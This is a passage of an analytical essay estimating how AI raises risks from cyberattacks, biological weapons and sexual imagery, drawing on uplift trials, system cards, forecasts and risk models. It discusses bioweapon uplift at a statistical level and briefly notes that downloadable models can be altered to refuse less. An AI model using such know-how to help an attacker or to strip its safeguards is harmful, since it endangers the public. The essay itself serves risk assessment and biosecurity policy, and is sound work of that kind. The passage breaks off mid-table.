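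Counting the Binance theft as AI-related would dominate any worldwide total, because it would add seven times the AI-related losses that the FBI recorded for all of 2025. It is more useful to estimate how much the AI tool improved the thieves' chances. Suppose they would have succeeded half the time without it and 60% of the time with it. Then one-sixth of the expected loss, a little over $1 billion, is due to the tool. That figure would be zero if the thieves would have found another way in, and the full $6.3 billion if the tool was their only one. Nobody outside the investigation can say which estimate is closest, and the investigators may not know either.

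Like Binance, other companies have given intruders a new target. VulnCheck counted 28 newly exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026, about 6% of its total. Companies often connect these products to sensitive data and other systems, which makes a break-in more valuable to intruders.

### The race to patch

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings by Claude through Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of important software. Garrity traced only 126 of them to published flaws, one of which attackers had used. He takes this as a sign of hype. It could equally mean that people can't check, report and fix flaws nearly as fast as models find them. Some of the findings may also be trivial, or software makers may have fixed them without publishing anything.

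The people who receive such reports are struggling. CIS's *Security Stagflation* describes backlogs that forced programmes that take them in to close, including one run by the makers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data. Organizations then have to install the patches. Verizon found that organizations fully fixed 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. Over the same period, the number of these flaws that the median organization had to patch rose from 11 to 16, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* (2026).

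As attacks get cheaper, more flaws compete for the limited time of the people who patch them, so each is likely to stay open longer. A rise in attacks could therefore cause at least a proportional rise in harm. With propaganda, harm rises more slowly than output because extra articles compete for the same readers, so each has less effect.

The speed of attack and the speed of patching work together. Suppose that owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every *h* days. The share still open *t* days after the patch comes out is

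2^(−*t*/*h*).

| Attack begins | Half patched every 43 days | Half patched every 10 days | Half patched every 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 80 days | 28% open | 0.4% open | Almost none |
| After 7 days | 89% open | 62% open | 20% open |
| After 1 day | 98% open | 93% open | 79% open |

If owners patch at the median speed Verizon reports, an attacker who moves in a week instead of 80 days can reach more than three times as many machines. Attacking after one day adds only another tenth, because nearly all the machines are still unpatched after a week. The change from a week to a day matters more for careful owners. If they patch half of their remaining unpatched machines every three days, an attack after one day finds four times as many open as an attack after seven. CISA now advises American agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days, which would have been fast enough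 when attackers took months but is too slow to stop an attack after one day.

An AI research agent, working without human help, found a flaw in software from the company BeyondTrust. The finding was made public so that customers could protect themselves, but within four days Google saw one group of attackers using the flaw, and five more followed within the week. On the assumptions above, about nine in ten slow patchers would still have been exposed. The discovery helped only customers who acted on it quickly, although the flaw might have done more harm if someone else had found it first and told nobody.

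Talos expects the surge in newly found flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code, and Garrity thinks wider access to the best models will help software makers more than attackers. Both predictions are plausible for a company like Microsoft, which can scan its programs before selling them, but less so for small websites. A third of the flaws in VulnCheck's 2026 list were in content management systems, the programs people use to run websites, and many of those sites have no one whose job is to install patches. AI can write a patch in minutes, but a hospital may still want to test it before restarting the machines its wards depend on.

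Organizations that patch late can still catch an intruder before the damage is done, as Lohn's model of layered defences assumes. The evidence that they do is mixed. Mandiant found that 52% of organizations in its 2025 investigations noticed the intrusion themselves, up from 43%. But intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11, and for 122 days in espionage cases. Criminals who specialize in breaking in often hand access to another group, and the median delay before they do so fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A security team may now have almost no time to respond to the first alarm before the second group arrives.

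## Biological weapons: knowledge, laboratory skill and materials

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon doesn't have to persuade anyone, but they do have to know what to do, obtain the materials and make the procedures work in a laboratory. A language model helps most directly with the knowledge, and that help adds much danger only if a lack of written guidance helped stop people before.

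For decades, scientists have published their methods for working with viruses and bacteria, so a patient reader could learn a good deal before chatbots existed. But very few groups have tried to use such knowledge to kill people, so there are only a handful of cases to judge from.

### Skill that is hard to write down

Reading a published laboratory method doesn't supply the tacit knowledge needed to carry it out. Biologists learn by practice, usually beside someone experienced, to recognize healthy cells, avoid contamination and work out which of many small mistakes ruined an experiment. Laboratory methods are full of instructions like a bread recipe's "knead the dough until it is elastic", which is little help to someone who has never felt elastic dough.

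In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses historical evidence to argue that laboratory skill is important. The Soviet bioweapons programme had thousands of staff and ample money, yet a new plant couldn't reproduce an older plant's work from the written procedures alone. It needed experienced people from the older site and years of further work. She also argues that secrecy held such programmes back by keeping teams from sharing what they had learned.

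Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, is the best-known example of a non-government group that tried to use biological weapons. It had money, members with science degrees and its own laboratories. In the early 1990s it attempted several biological attacks, none of which is known to have killed anyone. In 1995 it released nerve gas, a chemical weapon, on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people.

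Aum's biological programme probably failed for other reasons besides a lack of skill. Scientists later found that the bacteria it sprayed over a Tokyo neighbourhood in 1993 belonged to a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. Aum had the wrong material, and perhaps also lacked knowledge, since a competent adviser might have noticed the mistake. The case is good evidence that money and degrees are not enough, but weaker evidence that better advice would not have helped.

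Tacit knowledge can also become explicit over time. Manufacturers sell kits that replace steps researchers once had to master, and videos show movements that a written method leaves out. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites an analysis that calls the tacit-knowledge barrier overstated and reports that leading models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. But accurate guidance can still be too hard for a beginner to follow, and only laboratory trials with beginners can show whether it is.

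### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind, run by Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. Between June and August 2025, the participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

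The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI along with the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who graded the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

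The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks model how scientists make a virus from a known genetic sequence.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

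Only the last difference was statistically significant. The AI group also finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. The researchers broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

The result for the core sequence is weak evidence that AI doesn't help, because only four people with AI and five without it finished. If three more people in the AI group had finished, its rate would have been 9.1%, almost 1.4 times that of the other group. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only 36% of the time.

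To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in the trial, which also included handling small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it, but a fourfold gain is unlikely. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

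Small gains could compound over a long project. If five independent tasks each became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, success at all five would become almost six times as likely. But the trial shows no sign of this, since the same statistical model estimates that completing the core sequence became only 1.32 times as likely.

The trial also provides some evidence that beginners can learn laboratory skills without a teacher. More than half of the people without AI grew cells, a task the researchers had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, so video seems to convey some of what text can't.

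Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but those who used it more did no better at growing cells. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Participants with AI ordered materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones. Between the second week and the eighth, they became less convinced that AI was helping them, while participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

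A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial removed. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into one project. An attacker would also have to hide the work. But an attacker could spend more than the trial's four hours a day and eight weeks on the work, and could study at home, which participants weren't allowed to do.

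The models are also out of date. Participants mostly relied on those available in June 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the researchers caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate of the risk from the most capable models.

### On screen and at the bench

Beginners gain much more from AI when they do the whole task on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and design problems from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests that experts had taken, though the experts had at most 30 minutes per question, which may have lowered their scores.

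This interval lies just above the one from the laboratory trial, whose upper end was 2.62. The two figures measure different things, and Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such estimates directly. For example, a rise in accuracy from 5% to 21% would be a fourfold gain, even though most answers would still be wrong. Only ten people, none with a science background, worked on most of the written tests, so the estimate may not hold for other novices.

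A model can answer questions about laboratory problems better than specialists do without making a beginner competent in a laboratory. The Virology Capabilities Test covers problems that come up in laboratory work. Virologists answered 22.1% of the questions in their own specialties correctly, while o3 answered 43.8%. Participants in the Active Site trial could ask o3 anything for eight weeks, but about one in twenty completed the core sequence.

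Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory got a similar result in 2025, in a pilot with ten novices who tried to make bacteria produce a harmless human protein. Those with AI did somewhat better, but the difference could easily have been due to chance, and wrong answers from the model delayed some of them.

Mistakes probably cause longer delays in laboratory work than in answering written questions. Someone answering a written question can compare two models' answers in a minute. In a laboratory, a beginner may not notice a wrong choice of material for days, and then still has to work out whether the advice, the material or their own technique caused the problem.

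Even in on-screen tasks, people often fail to use a model's full abilities. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them. A trial in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) suggests that this problem gets worse on longer tasks. The company gave 20 people with no science background and at most an undergraduate education five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam, which anyone can download, and ten used a rival model, Kimi K3. They did no laboratory work.

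Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but without one Kimi user who scored 56, the Kimi average would have been 1.1. Yet both models had scored far above human experts on written tests about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, where Beam got 61% and the experts' reference score was 31%.

Reflection AI's trial can't establish the company's conclusion that neither model gives novices material uplift, because no participant worked without AI. The trial compares Beam with a model already in circulation, which helps the company decide whether releasing Beam adds danger but doesn't measure how much either model adds to an internet search. Beam also refused about 65% of high-risk biology requests in a separate test, so refusals may explain some of the zeros. Users who can download a model may be able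 to alter it to refuse less often.

The single score of 56 also deserves attention apart from the group average, although a plan with that score probably still wouldn't work. If many people used such models, the danger would come from the few who got the most out of them, and a trial with ten people per group is too small to estimate how rare those people are.

### People with training

Most beginners fail at the laboratory work, but this step has no fixed capacity, unlike a launderer who can process only ten payments. Better guidance should therefore lead to more successes even if the laboratory work stays just as hard. How many more depends mostly on whether the people who receive the guidance can use it.

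Suppose 1,000 people attempt a demanding but harmless procedure, and ten of them have laboratory training. Half of the trained people would find a workable plan unaided, and half could carry one out. Among the 990 beginners, one in 100 would find a workable plan and one in 1,000 could carry it out. On average, 2.5 trained people succeed and almost no beginners do. If AI gives everyone a workable plan, five trained people and about one beginner succeed. The beginners' chances rise a hundredfold, but the ten trained people account for most of the new successes.

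The conclusion depends on how hard the laboratory work is. If one beginner in 20 could carry out the plan, which is close to the completion rate in the Active Site trial, beginners would succeed about 50 times. Real projects are harder than that trial's simplified tasks, but nobody has measured by how much. Trained people might also have the knowledge already, in which case AI would mainly save them time. AI may give the most help to people between these groups, such as a biologist with good laboratory skills who has never worked with viruses.

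Early trials found little effect, including two from 2024 that Chan and colleagues review. OpenAI gave 100 people, half of them biologists with PhDs, questions about creating biological threats. Those with GPT-4 did slightly better than those with only the internet, but the difference was not statistically significant. The research institute RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without AI. Both trials used models much weaker than current ones.

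Trained people now write better plans with AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a trial with PhD-level biologists who had no background in weapons. They had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory plan for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any of which would have ruined the procedure.

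| Who wrote the plans | Number of plans | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview on its own | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better plans than six biologists who had only the internet. But even the best plan had two critical failures, so none would have worked as written. Biologists with Opus 4.5 did better than those with its successor, which suggests that chance or the conditions affected the results, since the Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three.

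A modest fall in the average number of critical failures can greatly raise the chance of a plan with none. If the 18 possible failures were equally likely and independent, an average of 6.6 would mean one plan in 3,700 had no critical failure. At 4.3 it would be one in 136, and at 1.8, the level Anthropic treats as notable, about one in seven. In practice, some steps are probably much harder than others. If almost everyone fails at the same two steps, the chance of a plan with no critical failure stays near zero until a model gets those steps right.

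Anthropic measured only the plan, and adds that even someone with a perfect plan would be far from carrying it out, because this kind of work is difficult even for experts.

The company's June tests of its next model, Claude Mythos 5, produced stronger evidence that AI can replace specialist knowledge. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists. Two of the three teams without a specialist outscored all three with one. Anthropic reports that graders estimated the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

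When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, using five biologists, the specialists did slightly better than the generalists, although graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were the specialists'. With so few teams, chance could easily change the order. The small gap between specialists and generalists is a more reliable finding, since it appeared both times. Neither exercise included teams without AI, so the graders could only estimate the time saved.

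Greatly reducing planning time may not shorten a whole project very much. If planning takes 72.5 days of a 250-day project and laboratory work takes the rest, cutting planning to two days shortens the project by 28%. The reduction would be larger if better plans also led to fewer failed experiments, which these exercises couldn't test.

Anthropic also had five teams use Mythos 5 to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Each team had a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled AI user. The teams reported that the model helped least with obtaining and producing the agent, the steps that the bottleneck argument relies on. Reviewers found critical gaps in every plan.

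Specialists in biology and biological defence who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. None rated it as highly as a world-leading expert. Anthropic found that users who knew enough to challenge the model were more likely to catch its errors, while others carried them into their plans. This would help explain why novices in the laboratory gained so little from models that outscored virologists.

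On this evidence, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 can't yet substitute for the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon. It had reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5, but said the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models and thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the decision depends mostly on weaknesses people noticed while using the model, such as poor strategic judgement. Such evidence is hard for outsiders to check, and a better model or a more skilled user could quickly overcome these weaknesses.

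Anthropic is more cautious about known weapons. It can't rule out that its strongest models would significantly help people with basic technical training, so it applies safeguards as if they would. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same division for its November models. The public model has strong biology safeguards, and biomedical organizations can apply for access to the other model.

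No published trial seems to compare trained people's laboratory work with and without AI. The laboratory trials used beginners, and the trials with trained people tested only written plans. This is a serious gap, because a better plan is most likely to matter for a biologist who is skilled in the laboratory but has incomplete knowledge.

### What could loosen the limit

Better models should make fewer of the mistakes that held back participants in the Active Site trial. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 43.8% for o3. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make far fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences, the task on which general models gave their participants the worst help. They suggest that augmented reality, which overlays instructions on what a person sees, might teach practical skills better than text.

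It is hard to predict how much AI will help beginners. In the trial, 40% of participants with access to AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph of their cells might have helped a model find the problem. Their four hours of training in using AI may not have been enough. People who have used AI every day for years could get more help from the same model, so uplift might increase even if models don't improve.

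Automation could reduce the skill a person needs. Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, a system in which AI agents direct a two-armed robot. The system grew cells about as well as people do by hand. In another study, an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which assembled the intended DNA in all three laboratory tests. Growing cells and assembling DNA are two of the three tasks in Active Site's core sequence.

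These robots worked in well-equipped laboratories with experienced scientists nearby. Someone has to buy the machine, set it up, load it and notice when it fails. For now, automation probably helps a skilled team more than a lone beginner. That could change if the machines become cheap, and reliable enough to need little supervision, as happened with many instruments that once required a specialist.

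Contract laboratories, which do experiments for a fee, offer a way around the skill limit because the customer doesn't need to know how to do the work. Some take orders online, and AI could help an inexperienced customer write a clear and plausible one. But the laboratory's skilled staff can ask what the work is for, refuse it or report it, so an attacker would have to deceive them.

AI is also improving the design of biological material. Chan and colleagues report that scientists used a model trained on DNA to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the viruses were viable. No published study reports doing this for a new human pathogen. The scientists already had the skills to build and test the viruses, so the result matters more for expert teams than for novices.

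### Checking DNA orders

Most people who need a particular piece of DNA order it from a company. Many suppliers compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a design on a computer into physical material. Refusing an order stops a buyer equally well no matter how good the buyer's instructions are.

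The banks that handled payments for spammers were in a similar position, and pressure on them disrupted many sellers at once. DNA suppliers have a harder task. A spammer needed a bank every day, so repeatedly losing one was costly, but an attacker may need only a few successful orders. If 19 out of 20 suppliers screen carefully, the attacker could still place those orders with the twentieth, provided they can find it. Much of the value of screening therefore comes from the last few suppliers to adopt it.

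Small machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory could weaken the control further, unless manufacturers build screening into them. Chan and colleagues also warn that AI design tools may make dangerous orders harder to recognize. AI agents have outscored experts on computer-based tests of designing such orders. But Anthropic, which has used one such test from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, doubts that the scores reliably predict whether the designs would work, and it plans to drop the test. Suppliers can also use AI to improve their screening, which they can test against real orders.

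Screening orders does little about people who already have legitimate access to dangerous material. A research laboratory employee may have the skill, the equipment and a plausible reason for an order. Checks on staff and sample storage, and colleagues who notice something odd, matter more in that case.

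## Few attackers and very large harms

A laboratory employee who could make a pathogen is dangerous only if she wants to use it, and hardly anybody wants to cause mass death. Few people could make one either, so people with both the ability and the desire should be extremely rare. On this view, the scarcity of attackers protects the public even if AI makes the science much easier.

The usual reply is that AI increases the number of people able to cause very large harms. Suppose one person in ten million wants to start an epidemic and 100,000 people could. If intent and ability are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.01. If AI raises the number who could to a million, and the share who want to stays the same, the expected number rises to 0.1.

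### How rare the intent is

Violent thoughts are common. In *Thoughts don't kill people*, Gavin reports a University of Michigan study in which over 7% of American adults said they had at some time thought about shooting someone. Acting on such thoughts is much rarer, and wanting to kill thousands of strangers is rarer still.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the rate of attempts by lone attackers, meaning one to five people who don't take orders from a state or terrorist group. Past cases suggest that about two people in 30 years might have pursued an epidemic weapon if they could. A comparison with plots to assassinate American presidents gives a rate about ten times higher. Righetti settles on 0.3 attempts a year per million biology PhDs with laboratory training, 0.03 per million science and engineering graduates, and 0.01 per million other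 people.

Righetti assumes that intent to attack is more common among skilled people, because they know the option exists and have more reason to think they would succeed. But they also have careers to lose, which might make intent rarer among them. The FBI suspects an anthrax researcher, Bruce Ivins, of the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, but one case can't show how common intent is among skilled people.

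Public records also miss attempts. They show about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

A deeper problem is that the number of past attempts depended on how hard the work was. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that a lack of capability has limited mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* goes further and claims that large numbers of people would want to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. Nobody can count such people, so this is a judgement. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State provide some evidence against it, because they directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person. An epidemic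 could kill their own supporters, although a lone attacker may have fewer people they want to protect.

### Rare success, large expected harm

Four numbers determine the average harm:

expected deaths a year = would-be attackers × chance that each tries that year × chance that an attempt succeeds × deaths from a success.

Suppose 200 people would like to start an epidemic, 1% of them try in a given year, and 0.5% of attempts succeed. On average, that makes two attempts a year and one success a century. If a success kills a million people, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year.

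Expected deaths are much lower than they would be if more people intended such attacks, but the small number of attackers doesn't cap them. If AI doubles the chance of success, expected deaths double, however few attackers there are. A small group of attackers also doesn't face the saturation that fraudsters face when they compete for the same victims.

Low average yields are more reassuring for spam than for attacks meant to cause mass death. The average spam email has to earn more than it costs, and no single order is large enough to make up for millions of failures. Someone who wants mass death doesn't need a good average return, because one success could outweigh all the earlier failures.

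The size of epidemics also varies widely. Most of the estimates Righetti compares put the average death toll of an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people between 1 million and 4.5 million. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million lowers the range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. A small chance of an extremely large epidemic therefore accounts for much of the average, and a record that happens not to contain one is a poor guide to that average.

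Researchers also could not tell from such a record whether AI had made things worse. In the invented example, there is a 90% chance that a decade passes without a successful attack. If AI raised the success rate from 0.5% to 0.8%, that chance would fall only to 85%, but expected deaths would rise from 10,000 a year to 16,000. Researchers can measure scam losses before and after AI, but for these rare attacks they have to rely on models and forecasts.

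### An estimate for lone attackers

In Righetti's model, a successful attacker must make the virus, avoid arrest and other practical failures, and start an epidemic. Righetti then imagines a future AI system that raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus from 1% to 11%. The system also helps people plan an attack, doubles the success rate of biology PhDs, and makes everyone except the PhDs twice as likely to try. The table shows the product of Righetti's central estimates for each group. A release here means an attack that gets as far as spreading the virus, and Righetti expects one in five releases to become an epidemic.

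| Group | Able now | Able with AI | Releases per 1,000 years now | Releases per 1,000 years with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 20,000 | 40,000 | 6 | 12 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 52,000 | 570,000 | 1.6 | 34 |
| Other people with enough money | 52,000 | 520,000 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Total | 124,000 | 1.13 million | 8 | 57 |

Righetti's own simulations give similar results, with the annual chance of an epidemic rising from 0.15% to 1.05%. The number of able people grows about tenfold, but the risk grows only about sevenfold because most of the newly able people belong to groups that are less likely to try.

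Part of that increase comes from the assumption that AI makes people more willing to try. Without that assumption, the table's last column would add up to about 34 releases, roughly four times the present number. So even if intent stays the same, more people are both willing and able, as the reply to the scarcity argument claims.

These results are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15% to about 13% a year, so its lower end is no higher than the central estimate without AI. Eleven experts and forecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower figures, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. The scenario also assumes a much larger gain for beginners than anyone has measured in a laboratory.

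### Strong and weak attackers

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) model an attack as a chain of independent steps. A few actors are very powerful and many are weak, and more powerful actors are more likely to complete each step. In the model, a successful attack probably comes from a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

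As a simplified example, suppose there are 10,000 weak actors for every strong one, all equally willing to attack. A strong actor completes each step of an attack 90% of the time, and a weak one 30%. If an attack takes ten steps, the strong actor is about six times as likely to succeed as the weak ones are to produce even one success between them. If AI makes four of those steps trivial, the weak actors can expect about 14 times as many successes as the strong one.

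One hard step can reverse this again. If weak actors pass one of the six remaining steps only once in 1,000 tries, the strong actor becomes the main danger, with about 22 times as many expected successes. Sandberg and Nelson likewise find that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit. Montague (2023) stresses that a single such step could change which actors pose the greatest threat. Hands-on laboratory skill is plausibly such a step, so AI that helps with everything else could leave weak actors nearly harmless until it also helps with laboratory work.

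States are the strongest actors, and some have used biological weapons. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* notes that Japan used plague to cause an epidemic in China during the Second World War. Because a state already has specialists, private data and advanced laboratories, Chan and colleagues expect AI to improve its programme by a smaller proportion than a lone attacker's efforts, but possibly with greater effect.

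### Help for beginners or for trained people

The main argument for worrying about beginners is that there are so many of them. By Righetti's figures, raising the laboratory success rate of science and engineering graduates by one percentage point adds about five times as many releases as raising the rate of biology PhDs by the same amount.

But the same AI model may raise PhDs' success rate by many more percentage points than graduates'. Raising the PhDs' rate from 20% to 40% would add six releases per 1,000 years. AI would have to raise the graduates' rate from 1% to almost 5% to add as many. Trained people can also recognize bad advice, and they might make a deadlier virus, which Righetti's model doesn't account for.

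Would-be attackers also need patience. Righetti estimates that about half of them drop out each time the work takes twice as long. Of those who put in a month, 32% would last three months and 8% a year. If AI cut a year's work to three months, four times as many people would stay long enough to finish. Righetti based these rates on past terrorist plots and a survey of specialists, and roughly checked them against how long people stick to diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions.

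Current models probably add more risk by helping trained people than by helping beginners. Biologists already write better plans with AI, but beginners who used AI in the laboratory trial did not complete the core tasks more often than those who didn't. Beginners could become the larger source of risk once models can teach laboratory work well enough. A developer that waits for beginners to succeed before adding safeguards could therefore add them too late to stop a skilled attacker.

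### What 77 forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists to predict the result of that laboratory trial and say what it would mean for the risk of an outbreak. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the answers of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

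| Share of beginners who complete the core tasks | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasts | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most respondents expected AI to help far more than it did. The groups were small, but virologists made the largest errors, perhaps because they underestimated how hard their own skills are to learn.

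The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's surprising result. Their view of the overall danger changed little. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

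Parry and colleagues then described hypothetical future trials. If 25% of beginners succeeded with AI, compared with 5% without it, the median risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. This is partial pass-through, since a fivefold gain in skill would increase risk 2.3-fold. If 50% succeeded with AI, a tenfold gain, the risk was 1.3%, or 4.3 times the 0.3% baseline.

A simple formula comes close to all three answers:

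risk in % = 0.2 + 0.02 × (beginners' success rate in %).

It gives 0.3% at a success rate of 5%, 0.7% at 25% and 1.2% at 50%. On this reading, about two-thirds of the present risk is unrelated to beginners' skill, and the rest rises in proportion to it. That would make sense, because the question covers accidents as well as attacks, and a laboratory leak doesn't depend on what a beginner can do. But some forecasters may instead have treated a successful trial as a sign that AI would also help trained people.

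In an earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. Those experts answered before the results of the laboratory trial came out. All of these forecasts are judgements, and a single year's outcome can't show whether a forecast of 0.3% was right.

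The 77 forecasters don't expect a fivefold gain soon. After seeing the result, they gave a median forecast for the AI group of 7% in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues warn that AI's scores on benchmarks have risen faster than most forecasters expected, so progress in the laboratory could also be faster than they expect.

### Whether AI could change intent

AI could lead to more attempts without making anyone more hateful. Someone who thinks a weapon would take a year to make and have a 1% chance of working may never start, but might if they thought it would take three months and have a 20% chance. Righetti assumes that AI doubles the rate of attempts because of this effect, and chose the factor of two by judgement.

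AI might also make people want to do harm. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, suggests that long, emotionally responsive conversations with a chatbot could speed up radicalization, though it acknowledges that the evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not prove a single causal pathway. Experiments on political persuasion show that chatbots can shift opinions on policy, but a shift of a few points in views on immigration is very weak evidence that a chatbot can make someone willing to kill. A chatbot could also talk someone out of violence.

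Reports of real attacks mostly show people using chatbots to plan. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes a 16-year-old in Finland who spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot before stabbing three classmates in 2025. It isn't clear from this case whether the boy would have attacked anyone without the chatbot, or whether the conversations hardened his views.

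Better statistics may not settle the matter, because attempts are so rare. At Righetti's rate, the 20 million science and engineering graduates with enough money would make about 0.6 attempts a year worldwide. If AI doubled that rate, there would be one extra attempt about every 20 months, and the authorities might never hear of it.

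## Harms that need no willing audience

Someone who makes a pathogen needs no audience, but still has to do very difficult laboratory work. Some other harms face no such obstacle once the content is made. The bottleneck argument assumes that harm is proportional to what gets through a later step, so an article nobody reads does no harm. This assumption fails if making the content is itself harmful, or if failed attempts also cause harm.

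### Sexual images of real people and of children

A teenager who uses AI to make a fake nude picture of a classmate may want it only for himself. If he shares it, she usually suffers far more, and it can humiliate her even if nobody believes it is real. This harm needs only the first of the five steps that most harms require.

Before AI, making a convincing fake image took editing skill or the money to hire someone who had it. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that distribution limits disinformation, but in *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* they list non-consensual deepfake pornography among the urgent problems that get too little attention because people focus on disinformation.

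Some people who want such images still depend on others to make them. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studies a board on the forum 4chan where users ask for sexual images of real people and other users produce them. The skill or effort required presumably still limits those who ask, but will limit them less as the tools become easier to use.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to have it removed. The table uses figures from three IWF publications, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) and *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026), and from a newspaper article, Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). The 2024 figure for still images is an estimate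 from the IWF's totals.

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated still images | about 7,000 | 4,512 | 6,310 |
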